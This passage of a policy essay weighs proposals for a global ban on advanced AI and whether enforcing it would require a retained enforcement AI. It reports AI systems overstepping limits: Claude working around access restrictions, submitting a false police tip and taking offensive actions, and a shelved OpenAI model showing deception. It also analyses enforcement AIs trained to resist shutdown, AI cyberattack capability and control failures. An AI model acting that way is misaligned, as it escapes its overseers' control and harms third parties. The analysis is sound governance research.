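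The Consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which is well above the limit for everyone else. It would first try to build systems of similar ability that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable ones, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which it would share among the members.

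The facility would have no internet connection, and staff would work in separate groups under strict background checks. The plan cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb design. A leak from the Consortium could be dangerous even if its own models were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest models much more powerful.

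Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore as a possible host for the facility. A single site would have the same weakness as the arsenal James Conant wanted to put in Canada, since whoever seized it would get everything. They also mention using fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. They do not say how member states would vote or who could order the facility to shut down, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

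In the original proposal, states enforce the ban and the Consortium does research, so the Consortium's models are not necessarily enforcement AI. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that Andrea Miotti co-wrote soon afterwards, also gave the Consortium the task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The organisation with the world's most powerful models would then be responsible for stopping its competitors, and using those models to do so would be an obvious step.

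*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) kept the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but no longer named a sole facility. An international agency would enforce the treaty and research "highly powerful" AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The draft requires states to prohibit the possession and use of AI above the limit, for civilian or military purposes. It contains no exception for the agency, so negotiators would have to add one or confine the agency to weaker systems. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, again included an official laboratory, an international research unit called GUARD.

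### Bengio's network of defensive laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), AI researcher Yoshua Bengio expected regulation to fail sometimes because some governments would regulate weakly, some companies and armies would cut corners, and criminals would ignore the rules. He therefore proposed that a group of democracies set up laboratories to build defensive AIs. These would protect people from "rogue" AIs, which are powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person chose those goals.

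To defend against rogue AIs, the defensive AIs would have to be more intelligent than them. Bengio thought that people who built rogue systems would probably rely on the latest published research, so the laboratories could stay ahead by keeping their own advances secret. Under a ban that held everyone else back, the defensive AIs would be retained enforcement AIs. However, Bengio proposed the network alongside regulation, not as part of a worldwide ban.

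*Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary by Bengio, proposes independent non-profit laboratories with mostly public funding. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance, and an umbrella organisation linked to a body such as the United Nations would coordinate them. The proposal emphasises avoiding a single point of failure. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of comparable power.

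This protection has limits. Each additional laboratory is another place where an AI could go wrong or be stolen. Harold Stassen's plan for five nuclear bases had the same problem. Laboratories that exchange methods may also share a flaw, so the AIs meant to stop a rogue system could fail in the same way it did. Bengio acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build an AI that was guaranteed to be safe. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, it may lag behind attack for a time, for example while engineers are still securing vital computer systems.

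Bengio later proposed a larger role for the network. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum, he suggested that AGI and superintelligence be developed by non-profit laboratories controlled by several governments and spread across different countries. These laboratories would build the most advanced systems as well as defences against systems built by others. He also wrote that a treaty would need ways of verifying compliance that did not yet exist.

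Bengio has so far founded one laboratory rather than a network. LawZero, a non-profit organisation set up in Montreal in 2025, works on "non-agentic" AI, which makes predictions and judgements but does not act on its own to pursue goals. The World Economic Forum's *LawZero* page lists the oversight of AI agents among its intended uses, and Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a system built to watch, judge and block other models. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named this work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million, which will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio's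 LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

LawZero's system would serve as a verification tool for a company that used it to check its own models. It could not block a rogue AI in a data centre whose owner had not installed it, so it covers only part of what Bengio wanted from defensive AI in 2023. If LawZero had to exceed the common limits to train the system, a ban like MIRI's would need an exception.

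Bengio's speech to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 did not mention the network. He called for licences for frontier AI and an agreement that no company or country should develop an AI that could cause large-scale harm. Read strictly, that agreement would also forbid a defensive AI powerful enough to cause such harm. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants controls similar to those on nuclear arms. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that he and Hinton joined that call in October. Their letter also asked companies to make AI breaches public. A regulator could oversee licences and breach disclosures without a frontier model of its own, though it might later ask for one if ordinary inspection failed.

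### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it keeps | Who holds it | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Existing models and monitored chips; possible training above the limit for approved uses | Present owners and approved developers | The technical body; the United States or China by veto |
| Consortium of Hausenloy and colleagues | One frontier project | An international organisation | The project itself, if it cannot prove a model safe; no outside authority named |
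| Treaty by Miotti | Research on highly powerful AI, with no written exemption from the limit | A future international agency | Left to later negotiations |
| Network proposed by Bengio | Defensive AIs stronger than rogue ones | Independent laboratories in several democracies | An umbrella organisation through its rules; the other laboratories as a counterweight |
| LawZero | AI that checks and blocks other models | One non-profit organisation | No treaty body |

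### Ball's objection

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the White House, objected that nobody could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He argued that the condition therefore implied a sanctioned place to build it, which would turn the ban into a plan for an official project.

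Supporters of a prohibition can answer that much of the evidence should come first. Bengio, who signed the statement, told the Security Council that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train before they train it. Scher and colleagues would want researchers to have been solving alignment problems for years before governments lifted the ban. Their possible conditions for lifting it also include a globally monitored development project, so they accept that an authorized place for this work may eventually be necessary. They oppose opening one now because an international body would know no more than a company about how to make superintelligence safe.

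Ball's argument is strong against anyone who expects complete proof in advance, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. But his argument does not show that the place must exist from the first day of a ban. Researchers could study existing models and test theories on small ones, then decide whether a larger experiment was worth the risk. It is uncertain how long that would be enough. If alignment researchers concluded that they could learn more only from stronger models, they would probably ask for an exception under "safety evaluations", and the coalition could end up authorising a frontier project it had never intended to create.

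## Whether enforcing an AI ban requires advanced AI

A coalition enforcing an AI ban could authorise an official frontier project for safety research or for enforcement. To justify keeping an AI for enforcement, it would have to name a task that weaker tools could not do. Enforcing a ban involves four tasks: finding hidden projects, establishing what they do, stopping them, and surviving an AI that escapes the ban. Inspectors, chip controls and ordinary software can do much of the finding and checking. The case for a more advanced AI is stronger when a project has to be stopped, and strongest when a dangerous AI is already loose.

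### Finding hidden projects

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need so much hardware. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as nearly 60,000 average American homes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that satellite images would easily reveal undeclared data centres.

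That is probably right for the largest sites, but not for small ones. A cluster of 1,600 H100s draws about 1.1 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, slightly more than a powerful electric shower.

A stronger AI could search more records and notice subtler patterns. However, investigators looking for a small cluster would usually lack information rather than intelligence, and a better analyst will not find 16 chips if no record shows where they went. A stronger AI would help most against a violator who used AI to forge invoices or sensor readings, because the enforcers' software might then have to be about as good as the forger's. Even then, an inspector can open a rack and count the chips without relying on the paperwork.

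### How fast a small cluster could break out

Sixteen unmonitored H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft if each chip always ran at its full 989 trillion operations per second. Developers rarely keep their chips that busy, and at 40 per cent of that speed the same run would take five years.

These times shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP after *n* years.

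| Years of progress | FLOP needed | 16 chips at full use | 16 chips at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 203 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 68 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 23 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 7.5 days |

The compute needed falls 243-fold over five years. After about four years and two months, the run would drop below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires permission. Someone with 16 chips could then train the model without breaking any of the training limits.

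Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and the danger may begin well above 10²⁴ FLOP. If it began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the times in the table would apply to a hidden cluster of 1,600 chips. Such a cluster would have cost about $50 million in 2025, which many governments could afford.

The coalition could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain, it would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon be monitoring personal computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

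### What research limits change

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. If the restrictions held the yearly gain in efficiency to 20 per cent, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 2.5 over five years. At that point, 16 chips at 40 per cent use would still need two years to complete the run.

A single discovery could undo much of this. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same 2024 estimate. A comparable advance would shorten a five-year run to about eight months, perhaps with little warning.

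Research is harder to watch than chips, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. This would be much less effective if AI did the research, because a hidden team could use existing models to look for better methods without hiring anyone under observation. The team might also make progress faster than human investigators could follow.

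This is a serious argument for giving investigators better AI, but the help would be limited, because a new training method may fit in a few pages of code and even a clever AI cannot read a file it has no access to. Controlling who may run the models most useful for research would address the problem more directly.

### Establishing what a project does

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they can measure its power use, question its staff and repeat some of its calculations. The main obstacle is that a company or army may refuse to show its code to a rival's inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could read the code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous new model. The two sides could erase the AI after the visit, so it would not retain secrets the way a human inspector would. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly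 plausible.

Such an AI would have to understand code well, but it would not have to be more capable than every other system. Getting both sides to trust it could be harder. The host might suspect the visitors' model of spying, and the visitors might suspect the host's model of covering up a violation. They could agree on one model that both had tested, on hardware both had examined. A frontier model would be a poor choice, because neither side would have had long to study it.

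A violator might use a more capable AI to write code that looked harmless. The coalition could respond with stronger AI, or it could put the burden of proof on the operator. MIRI's draft takes the second approach for medium-sized training runs by allowing only methods on an approved list. An inspector then has to recognise the approved methods and can reject anything else without working out what it does.

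### The American proposal for the biological convention

In September 2025, President Trump applied a similar idea to biological weapons. He promised an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but did not explain how it would work.

There has been little public sign of progress. In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI advances, especially where they affect biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the convention's members they still had no way to verify compliance.

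An AI could check laboratories' declarations against satellite images and the laboratories' publications and purchases. Suppose it screened 10,000 laboratories, five of which were secretly working on weapons. If it flagged 90 per cent of the weapons laboratories and only 1 per cent of the others, it would produce four or five correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Inspectors would still need permission to visit the flagged sites.

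Acting on an AI's alarms without an on-site inspection would be dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that remote verification is difficult without consent, and that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work. A stronger AI might raise fewer false alarms, but inspectors would still need permission to enter. Lewis also sees little current interest in formal agreements.

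A screening tool of this kind only provides advice. If it is wrong, inspectors waste a trip or miss a laboratory. An AI that can break into computers or shut down chips may do damage before anyone reviews its decision. The difference between the two depends on what the AI can control as well as how capable it is. If a coalition let the software that flagged suspicious data centres also cut them off, the verification tool would become an enforcement tool without becoming more capable.

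### Switching off chips and using force

The sanctions and chip embargoes that MIRI proposes need no advanced AI, and neither does prosecuting the people involved. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe chips that would stop working unless they regularly received a coded permission. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known points, and disable itself if someone had smuggled it abroad.

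Remote deactivation is more promising for future chips than for those already in use. Scher and colleagues warn that such methods are at an early stage and that owners could decline to install the necessary update. Similarly, Lewis argues that technical safeguards still need the political consent of all parties.

Each permission would also have to expire within hours, since 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in MIRI's draft in less than three hours. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would make such a cluster harder to assemble.

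If these measures failed, the coalition could use force. A large data centre depends on electricity and cooling, and an air force can destroy either without advanced AI. That may be enough to stop a weak state, but bombing a nuclear-armed one could start a war. A cyberattack might disable the data centre with less risk of escalation, so enforcers would have the most reason to want a stronger AI for cyberattacks.

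### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Either fear would give the government a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers.

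A state would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often. The victim might blame bad luck, because training is unpredictable. The state would then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Moving a data centre underground would give limited protection, because the site would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff, and construction would take three to five times as long.

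Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective without verification and the threat of force. But their argument also suggests that a ban could be backed by force without keeping an AI to enforce it. Their main precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that people wrote without AI and that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim's retaliation would be devastating, whereas a government may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence or whether sabotage would work. It is also unclear when ordinary AI development becomes an intolerable threat.

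Sabotage that looks like bad luck may delay a project, but it cannot deter a government that never learns of it. Open sabotage makes the threat clearer but carries more risk of war. Even a successful attack may only delay training, since developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the last good one.

The argument is most persuasive while dangerous projects need enormous, visible data centres. If efficiency keeps improving, rivals may be unable to find these projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help in that case. They also want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, which would give governments that followed their advice a reason to keep the best hacking models available.

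### The attack on a simulated company network

Those models may not have to be new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security than an earlier simulated network and no deliberately planted way in. The task was to gain administrative control of the network's research section without human help.

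*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The test was easier than attacking a well-defended organisation in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network ran automatic security software, but no people or AI responded to alarms. It was small, with no real users or cloud services, and some standard protection was off. A setup error also gave the models better access than AISI had intended.

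*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another evaluation of the model, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reported less dramatic results. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A secret military data centre would probably be closer to those targets than to Zero Energy, and its staff would be watching for intruders.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the developer or a government working with it could do, not what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November 2026, so a ban that allowed existing models to stay in use would allow this one. The coalition could therefore have an AI capable of disrupting some violators without training anything above the limit.

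A violator could use a model similar to the enforcers' to find and repair weaknesses in its own network, or to attack the inspectors. The enforcers might then want a better model. How much better would depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between a company network and an isolated military one.

### Surviving an AI that escapes the ban

If the other three tasks fail, the coalition may face a powerful AI controlled by a violator or by nobody. Defenders could disconnect networks, restore systems from backups and shut down the data centres running the AI. A ban would help because inspectors would already be watching most of the large clusters the AI could use.

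Small clusters would remain a problem. MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored, and those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. One lawful cluster could therefore run a very large stolen model, although training such a model on it would take far too long.

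Human defenders might also be too slow. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would succeed before ten the next morning. Defenders would need AI to respond that quickly, but they may be limited more by how freely they can use it than by its abilities. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker can tolerate breaking things, while a hospital that lets an AI alter its systems may cause the failure it fears, a risk that a more powerful model would not remove.

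Existing models and human experts might have no chance against a superintelligence that surpassed them at everything, which is why Yoshua Bengio wanted defensive AIs more intelligent than the rogue ones. This is the best argument that enforcement needs a very advanced AI. But even a defensive AI as capable as the rogue one might not be enough, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. A defensive AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still need time to make it and clinics to deliver it.

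The defensive AI would also have to exist before the emergency, so the coalition would have to build what it had banned in case somebody else did. It could instead keep only the means to build one, much as Jonathan Schell wanted disarmed states to keep the means to rebuild their nuclear weapons. A monitored cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. That would be far too slow against an AI already spreading through the world's computers, and it would leave little time to test the defender. It might be fast enough if inspectors discovered a hidden project that was still a year from success, but they could then also shut the project down by ordinary means.

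## Whether a retained enforcement AI would be the main alignment risk

A coalition that built an AI to defend against an escaped superintelligence would have to keep it for as long as the ban lasted. During that time the defender might itself pursue aims its makers did not intend, even if nobody stole it and its operators were honest. The argument that it would be the main remaining alignment risk has four steps:

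1. A ban that works holds everyone else back, so the exempt AI ends up among the most capable systems in the world.
2. Enforcement requires access to computer networks and the authority to act on them.
3. The AI's task may reward it for resisting interference, because violators will try to stop it.
4. The worst failures may appear only in situations that nobody can rehearse.

These steps do not show that the AI would fail. They suggest that a failure would be hard to foresee and hard to stop.

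### Which systems the argument covers

The enforcement AI may not be the most capable system at first, though this becomes more likely as the ban becomes more effective. MIRI's draft treaty would let people go on using existing models, and the enforcers might use one of those. They would pull ahead only if they trained their AI further while everyone else stopped training, or if they already had a better model that nobody else could copy. The enforcement AI's share of the risk would also grow partly because the ban removed other projects. If a ban removes nine of ten equally dangerous projects, the last one accounts for all the remaining risk, even if it is no more capable than before. The lack of a comparable system to help people stop it is what would make it more dangerous.

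How much access the AI needs depends on its job. A model that reads training code at an inspected site and reports whether the project is legal needs no network connection. A model that disables hidden data centres must be able to break into computers, and one that protects a power grid needs permission to change how the grid runs. An isolated research project might hold a much more capable system with far less access than either. The coalition could require a person to approve every operation, but this would lose much of the speed that made an AI attractive.

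Alignment researchers have long argued that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish a task once it stops running. Enforcement could make this worse. A violator would try to cut the AI's power, corrupt its data or send it forged orders to stand down, so developers would train it against simulated attacks and reward it for staying in operation, for example by restoring lost copies or ignoring suspicious commands. If the coalition later ordered a real shutdown, an AI with much practice at refusing such orders would have to recognize this one as genuine. Engineers could install a power switch that the AI cannot reach, but this works only while every copy runs on the coalition's computers. An AI sent into a violator's network might leave copies elsewhere.

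Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. Enforcers could still rehearse much of their work by building mock data centres, staging violations and issuing surprise shutdown orders, but they could not rehearse a fight with a real superintelligence without having one. American weapons laboratories have a similar problem with warheads they are not allowed to explode, but they can check their simulations against past tests. No such record would exist for an AI built to fight a superintelligence.

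| Kind of retained AI | Among the most capable | Access and authority | Task rewards resistance | Failures nobody can rehearse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that checks code or records | Not necessarily | Little | No | Few |
| AI for cyberattacks on violators | Probably | Broad, often outside the coalition's own networks | Yes | Some |
| AI for defence against a superintelligence | Yes | Broad, including vital infrastructure | Yes | Many |
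| Official frontier research project | Yes | Little, if isolated | Not directly | Some |

The argument therefore applies in full only to an AI that defends against superintelligence. Most of it applies to an AI used for cyberattacks, and very little applies to one that only checks code or records.

### How an agent differs from a stored weapon

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on what happened after the last. Warheads and anthrax cannot choose actions, so every deliberate harm in the historical cases needed a person. Somebody had to grow the spores for the 2001 letters, and a CIA official had to decide to keep the shellfish toxin. Safeguards could therefore focus on people, through background checks, locks and limits on access.

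Germs come closest to an exception because they can spread without anyone deciding to release them. The smallpox virus that killed Janet Parker in Birmingham probably travelled through a ventilation duct. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may search for a way out and look for another if engineers block the first.

The proposed UN forces are a better precedent in this respect, since soldiers have aims of their own. The mix of nationalities that Clark and Sohn proposed would have made it harder for officers to plot a coup. Copies of a single AI model would provide no such protection because they would all have the same training, so if one copy had a reason to disobey, the others would probably have it too. The coalition could use models from different developers, but this would help only if the models had different flaws.

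Much of the contrast with a stored weapon disappears when the AI is not running. A model on a disconnected disk is an inert file, so the main dangers are theft and misuse. The coalition could store its enforcement AI this way and start it only in an emergency. But the coalition would have to run the model to test it, and a model stored for years might contain little information about the software it was supposed to attack or defend.

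### What AI models did in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

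In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, more than 11 weeks later.

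Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This is the most relevant finding for enforcement, because an enforcement AI would have to defeat restrictions set up by violators while respecting those set by its own coalition, such as a treaty rule or an order to wait. A system could fail at this by trying too hard to finish its job, without any hidden plan to seize power.

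Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than some it reported in July and September from cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up to one of those cases, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 an edited transcript with stronger signs that the situation was real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions.

Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from the exercises they were given, did not hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases tried to stop. It considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That reassurance would not apply to an AI kept for enforcement, because it might routinely be told to carry out cyberattacks.

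OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The decision is mildly encouraging, since the company found the problem before release and gave up a product launch because of it. But OpenAI could wait for its next model, while a coalition that had just discovered a nearly finished superintelligence might have to choose between using a faulty AI and using none.

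*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.

None of this evidence comes from a purpose-built enforcer, and it is little help in estimating how often one would fail. Anthropic published examples rather than failure rates, and a false tip to a police website is far less serious than a catastrophe. A purpose-built system could also have narrower permissions and years of testing before anyone relied on it. But Anthropic has full access to its own models and good commercial reasons to control them, and it still could not make them reliably respect restrictions. A treaty organisation that built an enforcer now would have to use much the same methods.

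### One watched system or many

Supporters of a retained AI can reply that one closely watched system is safer than many competing ones. If ten projects each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 5 per cent, almost ten times the risk from a single project. An official project would also have no commercial rivals, so it could take longer over testing, and the best overseers could all work on the same system.

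Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, doubt that centralising AI development is enough to prevent loss of control. They rate the risks of several possible futures, including one in which the US government races to develop advanced AI in a single national project. They credit this project with a "centralized ability to implement safeguards", but rate its risk of losing control as high, the same as in a world of lightly regulated companies. Centralisation only lowers their rating for misuse, from high to low. They rate the risk of losing control as low only under an international halt.

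These ratings are judgements, and they apply only partly to an enforcer under a ban. The national project would be in an arms race, which gives its managers a reason to cut corners on safety. An enforcer whose rivals had mostly stopped would be under less pressure, at least until inspectors found a secret project. The ratings do show that people can accept the benefits of having a single project and still think it far too dangerous. The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that if one of ten systems fails, the other nine might help to contain it, a safeguard that a single system would lack.

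Others would answer that the coalition needs only narrow tools. This answer works well for detection, since a small model that flags unusual power use, for example, has no means of resisting anyone. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because breaking into an unfamiliar network takes planning, programming and the ability to recover from mistakes. A system that can do all this is already close to a general agent, whatever its official purpose.

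### The view that nobody can align it

Scher and colleagues reject a superintelligent enforcer for a more basic reason. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," they write, and they say this includes regulators and international bodies. Engineers cannot give a trained model a chosen goal by editing its internal numbers, and they cannot say with any certainty why it made a particular choice or what it would do in situations unlike its training.

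As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still trick the leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If developers cannot reliably stop a chatbot from cheating on a programming task, the researchers see little reason to expect success with a system far more intelligent than its overseers. Close supervision would not solve this, because supervisors might not recognise the failure until they could no longer correct it.

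This is a powerful objection to building one superintelligence to guard against another. It is weaker against an enforcer about as capable as existing models, which MIRI's own draft would leave in use. The evidence about tricks and loopholes is also indirect, because a model that gives way to a clever user is too easy to manipulate, whereas the fear about an enforcer is that it would be too hard to stop. In both cases, training has failed to produce the intended behaviour, but developers might solve one problem long before the other.

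Scher and colleagues want a ban partly to give alignment researchers more time. A retained AI might help protect the ban, and therefore that time. But the coalition could instead begin with chip controls and inspectors, and wait to use an AI until researchers knew how to make a safer one.

### When the largest risk is still worth keeping

An AI can be the largest remaining risk and still make the world safer. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Each is the annual chance that an AI causes a catastrophe, and the calculation assumes that these chances stay constant and that the sources of risk are independent.

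Suppose a ban has no retained AI, and illicit projects carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. Now suppose a retained enforcement AI cuts the illicit risk to 0.2 per cent a year but adds a 0.5 per cent annual risk of its own. The 20-year risk becomes 1 − (0.998 × 0.995)²⁰, or 13 per cent. The retained AI accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining risk, yet removing it would raise the 20-year risk by five percentage points.

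The retained AI is the largest remaining risk if its own risk exceeds the illicit risk that is left, which in this example is 0.2 per cent a year. It is not worth keeping if its own risk exceeds the amount it removes, which is 0.8 percentage points a year. Anywhere between those two figures, it is both the largest risk and worth keeping. Changing a single assumption can reverse the result:

| Assumption | 20-year risk without the AI | 20-year risk with it | Largest source with it |
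|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18% | 13% | Retained AI |
| The AI's own risk is 1% a year | 18% | 21% | Retained AI |
| The AI cuts illicit risk only to 0.8% a year | 18% | 23% | Illicit AI |
| Illicit risk starts at 0.4% a year and the AI cuts it to 0.08% | 8% | 11% | Retained AI |

If the AI does little to stop illicit projects, keeping it makes the world less safe, even though it is not the largest risk. If chip controls and inspectors have already made illicit projects unlikely, even a very effective AI would prevent too little to make up for the risk it adds.

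The risk from the AI itself is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see about a 10 per cent chance of future AI causing human extinction, and that Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023. Spread evenly over 20 years, these are about 0.5 and 1.1 per cent a year. The AI stops being worthwhile at 0.8 per cent, which falls between them. The estimates concern AI development in general, not a single enforcer under a ban, and Bengio later proposed defensive AIs. But they suggest that well-informed people could accept all the other assumptions and still disagree about whether to keep the AI.

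The risk might also come from a flaw the AI has had since the end of training, rather than from a constant yearly chance of catastrophe. A 10 per cent chance of a flaw that causes a catastrophe at some point in the 20 years gives about the same total risk as 0.5 per cent a year, but the coalition would learn much less from experience. If the flaw emerged only in a confrontation with a superintelligence, ten years without incident would be almost no evidence that the AI was safe.

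The value of waiting for alignment research depends on how dangerous the first version would be. Suppose researchers need ten years to reduce the AI's own risk to 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose also that illicit risk is 1 per cent a year without a retained AI and 0.2 per cent with one. Waiting ten years for the safer version gives a 20-year risk of 12 per cent. If the version available now has a risk of 2 per cent a year, using it until the safer version is ready raises the total to 22 per cent. If its risk is only 0.5 per cent a year, doing so lowers the total to about 10 per cent.

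## Who could misuse a retained enforcement AI, and what could stop them

Solving alignment would not remove the risk of misuse. An enforcement AI that reliably obeyed its operators would also obey operators who wanted to seize power. The country that hosts the AI could seize it, a few people inside the coalition's authority could use it for their own purposes, the authority could expand its own mandate, or someone could steal a copy.

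### Seizure by the host country

To seize the AI, a host government would have to take over the data centre and find people able to run the model. It would have large advantages, since its police guard the roads and its grid supplies the power. If the AI could break into foreign networks, the host might be able to use it against rival armies, banks and power stations within hours.

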